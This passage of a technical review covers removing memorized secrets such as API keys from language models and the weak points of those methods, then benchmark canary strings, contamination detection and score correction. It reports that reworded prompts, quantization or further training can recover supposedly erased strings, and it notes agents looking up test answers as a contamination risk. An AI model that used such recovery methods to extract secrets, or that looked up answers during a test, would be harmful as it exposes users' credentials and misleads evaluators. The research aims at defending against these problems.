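| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1/16 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1/660 | −1.00 | +0.06 |

Gradient ascent starts slowly on a well-memorized string and speeds up as the model forgets it. It should stop when the probability of each correct hex digit falls to 1/16, which is chance, but the updates are then close to their largest, so someone has to end the process in time. Training on fresh random keys instead would level off at 1/16 by itself, but it would need many different keys, because the model would memorize a single replacement. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar method for leaked numbers. It replaces the digits with others and calculates one update that gives the corrected text more weight and the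 original less. The size of that update determines whether it goes too far.

Gradient ascent also damages other abilities. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports a model that scored 58.9% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Its score fell to 58.2% after gradient ascent with a loose criterion for forgetting, and to 20.5% with a stricter criterion. The paper's own method met the stricter criterion and kept the score at 58.2%.

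Most developers therefore add a *retention term*, which penalizes changes to the model's predictions on other text. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) went further and applied gradient ascent only to the secret inside a code file. Their method, CodeEraser, minimizes

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(s) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(c) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(s, x)$$

Here $s$ is the secret, $c$ is the code around it and $x$ is other code that the model should still predict well. The first term raises the loss on the secret, and the second keeps the loss on the surrounding code low. The third rewards differences between the new and old models' predictions on the secret and penalizes such differences on the other code.

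### Secrets in code models

Chu and colleagues ran a secret scanner over about 5 million Python files and found sensitive strings such as e-mail addresses, IP addresses and keys in 18% of them. For each of five code models, they collected 10,000 files whose secrets the model had memorized well, then removed the secrets in 32 files at a time from the model. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

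| Method | Tokens of the secrets predicted correctly | Programming problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 61.1% |
| Gradient ascent on whole files | 24.2% | 40.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a retention term | 16.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeEraser | 8.5% | 61.7% |

CodeEraser took about 47 seconds per file and had almost no effect on the model's programming ability. This is the best evidence that developers can suppress individual secrets quickly and with little side effect, but the criterion for success was weak. Chu and colleagues counted a secret as forgotten once the model predicted it no better than unseen code, where it got 41% of tokens right. Ordinary code is far more predictable than a key. If each token is one hexadecimal digit, a model that has forgotten the key should get only about 6% right.

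The final 8.5% may be close to the correct value, but the mixture of e-mail addresses and keys makes it impossible to tell. Accuracy is also a poor measure of overshooting, since a 128-bit codelength gives about 6% correct digits and a 300-bit codelength gives none. The result for another model, CodeGen-2B, is more doubtful. After CodeEraser, it still predicted 31.7% of the secrets' tokens, which met the criterion because its threshold was 53.6%.

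### Damage to neighbouring data

The Hubble models allow a stricter test because researchers know how often each inserted text occurred in the training data. Wei and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens and tried to remove half of the texts that had been inserted 256 times while keeping the other half. Ideally, the model would then predict the removed texts only as well as the standard model, which was not trained on them, and predict everything else as well as before.

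Wei and colleagues tested three methods with many settings, on book passages and on the invented biographies. Two of the methods, RMU and RR, disrupt the network's internal activations on the text to be removed, while SatImp retrains all the parameters with a modified loss. None reached the target, though SatImp came closest. As the models lost the half chosen for removal, they also got worse on the other half and on similar texts they had never seen. When the researchers used the texts to be kept as the retention data, the overall pattern stayed the same, but RMU and RR did worse.

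The damage to unseen biographies suggests that the methods erased part of what all the biographies share, such as the template. The equivalent for the invented key would be the last row of the first table, where fresh keys also become harder to predict. Each biography ends with a random identifier, but Wei and colleagues did not report how well the methods removed the identifiers alone.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven removal methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies. Only one preserved the model's other knowledge well enough to pass, and its answers showed that something had been removed. Only four methods fully passed the test for such signs.

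Tiwary and colleagues also ask whether a developer can prove to a user that the deletion took place. They compare a text's probability under the original and new models. For a properly removed key, the gap would be 125 bits. An outsider with access only to the new model could not distinguish that key from any other, so a developer could prove to the user that a random string was deleted and still keep the deletion secret from outsiders.

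Their own procedure doesn't aim for this end state. If a method leaves too small a gap, further training widens it to a fixed 6 nats (8.7 bits) per token. For a key of 16 tokens, this adds 139 bits, raising a 3-bit codelength to 142. For a key of 32 single-digit tokens, the result is 280 bits, which clearly overshoots. To hide the memorized string, the system generates answers with the original model and rejects any to which the new model assigns a much lower probability. This may protect users of a hosted service, but the system still contains the string, and anyone who obtained the original model's parameters could extract it.

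### Editing weights by their curvature

Other methods try to find the parameters that store a string and change only those. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for them using *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the parameters move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, the loss bends sharply in a few directions. These directions differ from text to text, so when the loss is averaged over a large collection, it looks flat along each of them but still curves noticeably along directions that many texts share.

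The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each chosen weight matrix $W$, record the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the activations, $v_j$, and of the gradients, $u_i$, with their strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. Rank all pairs of directions by the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$, which estimates the average curvature. Keep the top pairs that together make up 60% of the total, and call this set $S$.
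4. Replace the matrix with the part of it that uses these pairs:

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Merullo and colleagues edited MLP weights in three late layers of OLMo 2 7B. The share of memorized web passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, the share fell to 16.1%. After a competing method that needs a list of passages to remove, the model still recited 6.0% of the web passages and 60.0% of the quotations exactly.

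The edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The edited model's scores were 95–106% of the original's on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source text to consult, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

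The method reduced recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. Information that the model uses for very few texts looks flat when averaged over many texts, whether it is a chief executive's name or a leaked key. The method therefore reduces recitation in general but is poorly suited to removing one particular key. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that it removes memories completely.

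### Memorization Sinks

A developer can also prepare for removal during training. The obvious approach is to let repeated texts update only a reserved set of neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried this in *Memorization Sinks* and found that the model learned less from the data. The rest of the network also came to depend on the reserved neurons, so removing them damaged the model further.

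Their own design lets every text train the shared neurons:

1. Reserve 30% of the neurons in each MLP layer as a pool and share the other 70% among all texts.
2. Give each document an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is active for it. All copies of a document get the same identifier.
3. Train the model. The pool neurons for one document are inactive for most others, so other data overwrites less of what they store.
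4. Switch off the whole pool after training.

A standard model reached a loss near zero on short stories that it saw 128 times. With the pool switched off, the loss on these stories was about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the design closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unseen stories without increasing the loss on new text compared with standard training.

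Ghosal and colleagues tested the pool only on stories. If a 128-bit key behaved the same way, 66% of the full codelength would be 84 bits, so the model would still hold 44 bits of the key. The method also worked much less well when identifiers were inconsistent in 50% of cases, though it tolerated 10%. A key pasted into a hundred programs would have a hundred different identifiers, so the shared neurons would probably learn it.

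### Altered prompts

A model that no longer recites a string when given the original prompt may still recite it when given a slightly different one. Jing Huang and colleagues tested this on passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized. After applying a removal method to a passage, they tried about 1,000 altered prompts. Some were shorter or included the first few tokens of the continuation, and others replaced words with similar ones. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that the model still recited with the most successful prompt of each kind.

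| Removal method | Original prompt | Shorter or longer prompts | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning a few parameters | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The share of passages recoverable in full rose from 22% to 56% for gradient ascent and the fine-tuning method. Switching off neurons was more robust, but the model often produced repetitive text. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on their curvature edit, and the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

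Longer prompts are especially relevant to keys because they would expose a method that has suppressed only the first token, as in the example of 120 and 8 bits. But a longer prompt can also make prose easier to guess, so part of the extra recall may come from the model's knowledge of English, which would not help with a random key.

### Recovery after quantization or further training

*Quantization* rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that it can also restore removed knowledge, in one case raising retention to about 89%. Unlearning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so the old and new values often round to the same number. With rounding steps of 0.01, for example, 0.0312 and 0.0309 both become 0.03.

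*QUAIL* (2026) argues that rounding erases the effect of unlearning if most parameters have moved by less than half a rounding step. This threshold is too high, because a parameter close to the boundary between two rounded values can switch after a tiny change. If parameters are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 3% of a step switches about 3% of them, and a change of nearly half a step switches nearly half. Still, the small updates that protect a model's other abilities are the easiest for rounding to erase. CodeEraser's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ suggests that its results need to be tested after rounding.

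Newer removal methods are less easily undone by rounding the model's weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a verbatim memorization score of 1.1 on news articles after unlearning, which rose to 5.8 when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. On books, the score stayed at 0.9. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of the removed knowledge at 4 or 8 bits, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general ability. These tests used news, books and hazardous knowledge, so they don't show what happens to a random key.

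Further training can also bring back removed strings, and Merullo and colleagues expect their edit to have this weakness. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) provides some evidence that removal can last, since sequences stayed forgotten while the researchers removed others. But this is a mild test, because the additional training was just more unlearning.

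Random strings would allow a much clearer test of whether a memorized string has been removed. When a model relearns a removed passage from related text, it may be recovering a memory or learning the content again. No other text contains information about a random key. If training on other data lowers the key's codelength from 128 bits to 90 while fresh keys stay at 128, the parameters must still have held part of the key. There is no direct evidence of this kind for API keys.

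### Are random strings easier to isolate than prose?

Jing Huang and colleagues argue that memorized text is so entangled with general language ability that removing it will always be difficult. They compared two copies of a small Pythia model trained on the same data, except that one copy's data also included inserted passages. The copy trained without these passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of their tokens.

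For the other tokens, the researchers transferred activations from the model that had memorized a passage to the one that hadn't. Some transfers made the second model produce the next memorized token. At most layers, more than half of these successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own attention or MLP component for the next step, so general training had already produced much of what was needed. At a few early layers the share was only around 30%, which suggests that those layers stored part of the passage. No single-layer transfer reliably produced four tokens in a row. The experiment included shuffled passages, but the results combine them with normal text.

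The most direct comparison of random strings and prose comes from Ghosal and colleagues. They trained one model on 100 stories and another on 100 stories with random tokens attached, repeating each set 128 times. Then they used two methods to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. Both methods damaged the model less when the text was random. One of them, which estimates each neuron's contribution from gradients, was very effective at removing the random strings but less effective on the stories.

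Merullo and colleagues' experiment with images supports the same conclusion. They trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, then applied the curvature edit. The edited classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing random information therefore improved general performance, whereas removing recited text from the language model had worsened it. However, learning a wrong label harms a classifier's predictions on other images, while memorizing a key does little harm to a language model's other predictions.

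The difference may arise because a model can use its knowledge of English to fill gaps in a half-erased passage, so a method has to remove more of the passage or damage that knowledge. The model can't infer the missing parts of a random key from the rest. It may still use general machinery to recognize the file and look up the key, but removing the key's 128 bits doesn't require removing that machinery, which the model needs for other text. Nguyen and colleagues found that MLP and attention layers play different roles, which fits this explanation.

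Random strings are probably easier to isolate, but the evidence comes from small models and artificial data. Ghosal and colleagues counted any rise in loss as forgetting, so the loss on their random strings may have risen above that of strings the model had never seen. There is no direct evidence on whether any method can raise the codelength of a memorized key in a large language model to that of fresh keys, and keep it there under altered prompts, quantization and further training. The Hubble models would be suitable for testing this because they have memorized random identifiers.

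## Canary strings in benchmarks

Researchers put random strings, called canary strings, in the files of AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions used to compare models. The strings let developers find the files and keep them out of training data. A model that has trained on the questions may answer from memory, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call this *contamination*.

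### One string in every file

BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tests, introduced the *benchmark canary string*, a fixed random identifier in hexadecimal digits that is included in a notice in its task files. A developer can search a training set for this string and delete every document that contains it. The search takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the questions. Accidental matches are practically impossible because a standard random identifier of this type has 122 random bits.

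The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* describes how the use of canary strings spread. Later benchmarks made their own strings, many of which contained the BIG-bench string, so a developer who filtered for the original would also remove benchmarks they had never heard of. People writing blog posts about AI evaluations also used the BIG-bench string.

Models memorize the string as a side effect. Researchers who plant a canary to measure memorization know how many copies they inserted, but outsiders don't know how often the BIG-bench string occurs in a company's training data. Still, *BetterBench* (2024), a set of recommendations for benchmark authors, recommends including such an identifier so that developers can filter the files out and benchmark authors can find out who trained on them.

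Both uses depend on the string staying with the questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, point out that copies of test questions circulate without the string and that anyone can remove it. Many test sets also draw on older sources that never contained it. An automatic cleaning tool that replaces keys and other secrets with placeholders, as in the procedure of Tu and colleagues, might also replace the identifier in the string but leave the questions.

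Encryption protects public test data without any action by the model developer. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting the files in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can open the archive, but an automatic crawler normally won't. Compression without a password isn't enough, since some crawlers unpack archives. An encrypted file is unpredictable data, so a model that trains on it learns nothing about the questions. The method works only if nobody tries to cheat or posts the decrypted questions. Jacovi and colleagues therefore also recommend a licence that forbids redistribution in altered form.

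### Which models recite the string

People have reported that at least six models can reproduce the BIG-bench string:

| Model | Released | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Second-hand report of recital |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Second-hand report of recital |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Second-hand report of recital |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Recited at the third prompt in an informal test |
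| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Report of recital in a blog post |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Report of recital in a blog post |

These are informal tests with few prompts, and they are easy to get wrong. The person who tested Llama first used Meta's website, where the model looked the string up online. The successful test was on another site, where the tester believed the model had no search tool. The same person tried GPT-4o mini, which made up a short hexadecimal string. That model seemed not to know the benchmark when its name was in all capitals, but it usually recognized the official spelling.

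There seem to be no published tests of models released in 2026, so the table doesn't show whether current models still recite the string.

### What developers say they filter

According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Dave Orr, who works on AI products at Google, has confirmed that Google chooses not to filter by canary string. Google instead looks for the benchmark questions themselves. The post argues that this method is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, as well as text such as a blog post in which a model works through test problems or a discussion among ornithologists about a benchmark question on hummingbirds.

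A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, apparently also Orr, replied that Google's method was the stronger of the two, but that they would prefer to use both. Google's method should catch the hummingbird discussion and the worked problems whether or not the string is present. The reply is right about the hummingbird discussion, since ornithologists have no reason to quote a canary string. But the critics have the better argument about little-known benchmarks, because a developer can't search for questions it doesn't have. The table shows what each filter would do with five kinds of document.

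| Document | Filter by string | Filter by question text |
|---|---|---|
| Test file of a well-known benchmark, with the string | Removed | Removed |
| Copy of its questions without the string | Kept | Removed |
| Test file of an unknown benchmark that includes the BIG-bench string | Removed | Kept |
| Blog post that quotes the string but no questions | Removed | Kept |
| Reworded questions without the string | Kept | Often kept |

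The fourth row could explain why Gemini 3 Pro recites the string even if Google's filter works as intended.

The last row shows a weakness of both methods. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large text collections, uses a common form of text matching. It takes the 50-character stretches that begin at each word of a question and calculates the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus. A question counts as "clean" if the share is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. For a 50-word question of average word length, changing one word in the middle removes about a fifth of the matches, and changing every eighth word removes them all. The question would then count as clean, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

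Contamination through text with the same meaning may be common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a search of 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data found high rates of passages close in meaning to test questions. Comparing meanings takes much more computation than searching for a fixed string, which may be why the search covered only a sample of the pretraining data.

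Anthropic's case is less clear. The post's author thinks the company's public statements strongly imply filtering by canary string, and finds it mysterious that Claude Opus 4.5 can recite one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods, which neither confirms nor rules out a search for canary strings. A filter could also work as intended and still miss copies of the string that are cut off or formatted differently.

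Outsiders can rarely check such accounts. Zhang and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found enough public information about overlap with test sets for only nine. Four had open training data, and the other five had published their own analysis. Filtering training data can't stop an agent from looking up the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists reviews of tool calls and network logs among the checks for this.

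### What recital shows

If a model recites the BIG-bench string without a search tool or the string in its prompt, the string was in its training data, because guessing it is practically impossible. It probably appeared there many times, since Jing Huang and colleagues found that Pythia models very rarely recite arbitrary text after a single exposure.

It may also have occurred in varied surroundings. Hubble's models could reproduce a person's random identifier after the whole biography, but not when the prompt contained only the name. The person who tested Llama asked for the string by the benchmark's name, which is closer to the harder case. Blog posts and code that mention both would give a model practice at connecting them. (Llama 3.1 405B is also about 50 times larger than the largest Hubble model and may simply be better at this.)

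But a model that recites the string may not have trained on the test questions, because blog posts and code can quote the string without the questions. Zhang and colleagues mention this risk of false positives. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives separate evidence for GPT-4. It discloses that parts of BIG-bench got into the training set by mistake, so the company left the benchmark out of its reported results. For the other five models in the table, recital makes contamination more likely but doesn't establish it.

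Failure to recite the canary string is even weaker evidence about whether a model trained on the benchmark. The string may have been too rare to memorize, the prompt may have been poor, or the model may refuse to repeat identifiers. A developer could also have removed the string from the training data but kept the questions.

A model can also train on a test set without a canary string revealing it. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that the only data it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, was the public training set. It later corrected this because the training data had also included the public test set. The corrected document reports scores on a semi-private set that was not in the training data. The information came from the developer's own records, which are better evidence of what a model trained on than any text a user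 can get it to recite.

### A better test of the string

A tester with access to the model's probabilities can compare the model's codelength for the real identifier with its codelengths for newly generated ones, as with a planted canary or a data watermark. This test doesn't require the model to recite anything.

Suppose each fresh identifier takes 122 bits to encode under the model and the real one takes 100. The model is still very unlikely to recite the string, but the chance of a reduction this large by luck is at most $2^{-22}$, or about one in 4 million. Refusals don't affect the test, because the model doesn't have to answer a question. Like the watermark test, this one requires token probabilities, which anyone with enough computing power can get from a model with public weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

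Even a clear result would show only whether a model had trained on the canary string, not whether it had trained on the benchmark's questions. To find out about the questions, benchmark authors could keep the shared string for filtering and add a second identifier to each file, unique to that file and published nowhere else. A model that gives this identifier an unusually high probability has very likely trained on that file or a copy of it. Each identifier would be rare and leave only a weak trace, so the authors would have to combine results from many files.

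*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents for discrimination, publishes one canary token in its code repository and attaches the same token to every question in an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the token, the paper treats this as a sign of ordinary contamination, or of a leak from the unpublished set if the model's developers never had access to the repository. But it is hard to show that no crawler ever copied a public repository. Using separate tokens for the repository and the unpublished set would avoid this problem.

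The rule for detecting the token also accepts near matches, to allow for a wrong character or an inserted space. Of the token's 28 characters, 22 are the benchmark's name and other fixed text, and only six are random-looking hexadecimal digits, which carry 24 bits. A model that knows the format and makes up the digits would match at least 79% of the token. A safe threshold for near matches has to be well above that, and a longer random part would make it easier to set.

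### Tests that use the questions

The order of a benchmark's questions can also serve as a random string. If every order of 100 questions was equally likely, the published order carries about 525 bits. Oren and colleagues test whether a model gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions. *Excess Separability* (2026) rates this as the most careful statistical test that doesn't need the training data. The test detects only the file as a whole, so it misses reworded questions and questions that entered the training data individually.

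Another check compares a model's results on old and new questions. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten pre-2021 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. Newer problems might also be harder, so the comparison needs questions of similar difficulty.

### How much contamination raises scores

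Wei and colleagues inserted questions from several standard benchmarks, among other texts, into Hubble's training data. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of each question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA (short factual questions), HellaSwag (picking the right continuation of a text) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

One copy is far too few for a model to recite a random identifier, but choosing between two answers takes only 1 bit and choosing among four takes 2. A slight change in probability can turn a narrow miss into a correct answer. A model can therefore gain points from leaked questions without being able to recite any canary string that leaked with them. (BIG-bench is a partial exception, since one complete copy of the collection contains the string in many files but most questions only once.)

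The models learned those questions, but on questions that Wei and colleagues had left out, they improved only slightly on PopQA and in some settings of HellaSwag, and they got worse on WinoGrande. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and models that had seen one sentence did worse on its partner than on unrelated new sentences. A model trained on WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form also became less accurate on fill-in-the-blank versions of the same questions as the number of training copies increased.

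Models trained on reworded MMLU questions, which come from school and professional exams, could not answer the originals. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Yang and colleagues, cited in *Excess Separability*, in which training on reworded test questions raised scores. The effect may depend on how many versions are in the training data and how late in training they appear.

Models must see a test set many more times for it to raise their scores when the answers are written solutions than when they are multiple choice. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with full solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, around 100 raised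 them sharply, and with the most copies the models solved nearly all the problems. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training tokens, much more than an accidental leak would normally produce.

The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. The 344-million-parameter model solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems, no matter how many copies of the originals it had been trained on.

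Training on a single copy of the test set lowered the loss on it, in most cases below the irreducible loss that the researchers had estimated for models trained without it. That estimate is doubtful because, at 3.594 nats (5.2 bits) per token, it is more than twice the estimated minimum for ordinary English, probably because it is an extrapolation from five small models. The result is compatible with Jing Huang and colleagues' finding that models don't recite text after one exposure, although the researchers suggest that the two may conflict. A model's total loss on a solution can fall by many bits without the model being able to write the solution out.

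The model reproduced memorized solutions much less reliably when it sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, as expected. A model that gives each memorized token a probability of 99% gets them all right at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it has a 37% chance of sampling 100 in a row correctly and less than a 2% chance of sampling 400.

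Later training can hide contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on the test problems fell in models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of those test problems and rose in models that had trained on more. They suspect that the heavily contaminated models forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems. Training for longer on fresh text also diluted the effect of the copies, as in Hubble.

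### Correcting scores with planted questions

A developer can also measure contamination by deliberately adding a little. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose inserting a few randomly chosen test questions into the training data a known number of times. With these questions as canaries, the developer can measure how the model's loss differs between questions it has seen and questions it hasn't, and use this to estimate the probability $c_i$ that any other question $i$ was in the training data.

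The simplest correction gives less weight to questions that the model has probably seen. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-c_i)}$$

This goes wrong if the leaked questions are harder or easier than the rest. A second method therefore keeps them and estimates how the model would have done on them without the leak. It uses another language model to judge each question's difficulty, which gives a probability $q_i$ that the model would have been right anyway:

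$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[c_i\,q_i + (1-c_i)\,y_i\right]$$

Suppose four of a test's ten questions have leaked, and the model answers all four correctly, along with three of the six unseen ones. Its raw score is 70%. If the developer knows exactly which questions leaked, the weighted score is 3/6, or 50%. But if the leaked questions are so hard that the model would have had only a 25% chance on each without the leak, its expected score without the leak is 40%, which matches the combined formula.

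Wei and colleagues tested the corrections on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took the true score from the matching model without insertions. Each simulated test had 500 questions, 30% of which had leaked. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
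| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined method works well when leaks are random and frequent. With a single copy, it does slightly worse than no correction because the loss hardly distinguishes leaked questions from others. The leak also adds little to the score in that case. When only easy questions have leaked, both corrections make the score considerably less accurate, since the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't tell from the corrected score alone whether it is more accurate than the original.

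Only about ten planted questions are needed to calibrate the estimate of $c_i$, because the calibration fits only two numbers, while estimating $q_i$ takes several hundred questions that the model hasn't seen. The planted texts don't have to come from the same benchmark. Calibrating a related measure of memorization on Wikipedia passages reduced the weighted method's error on heavily leaked MMLU questions from 13.1 to 5.5 points. At 16 copies, this calibration didn't help, and the error was 6.9 points, compared with 6.4 for no correction.

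The simulations cover only exact copies, so they don't show how well the method would correct for reworded questions. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, since outsiders can't insert texts into the training data at known rates. If the developer released the planted texts along with the model, outside researchers with access to the model's probabilities could calibrate their own corrections.
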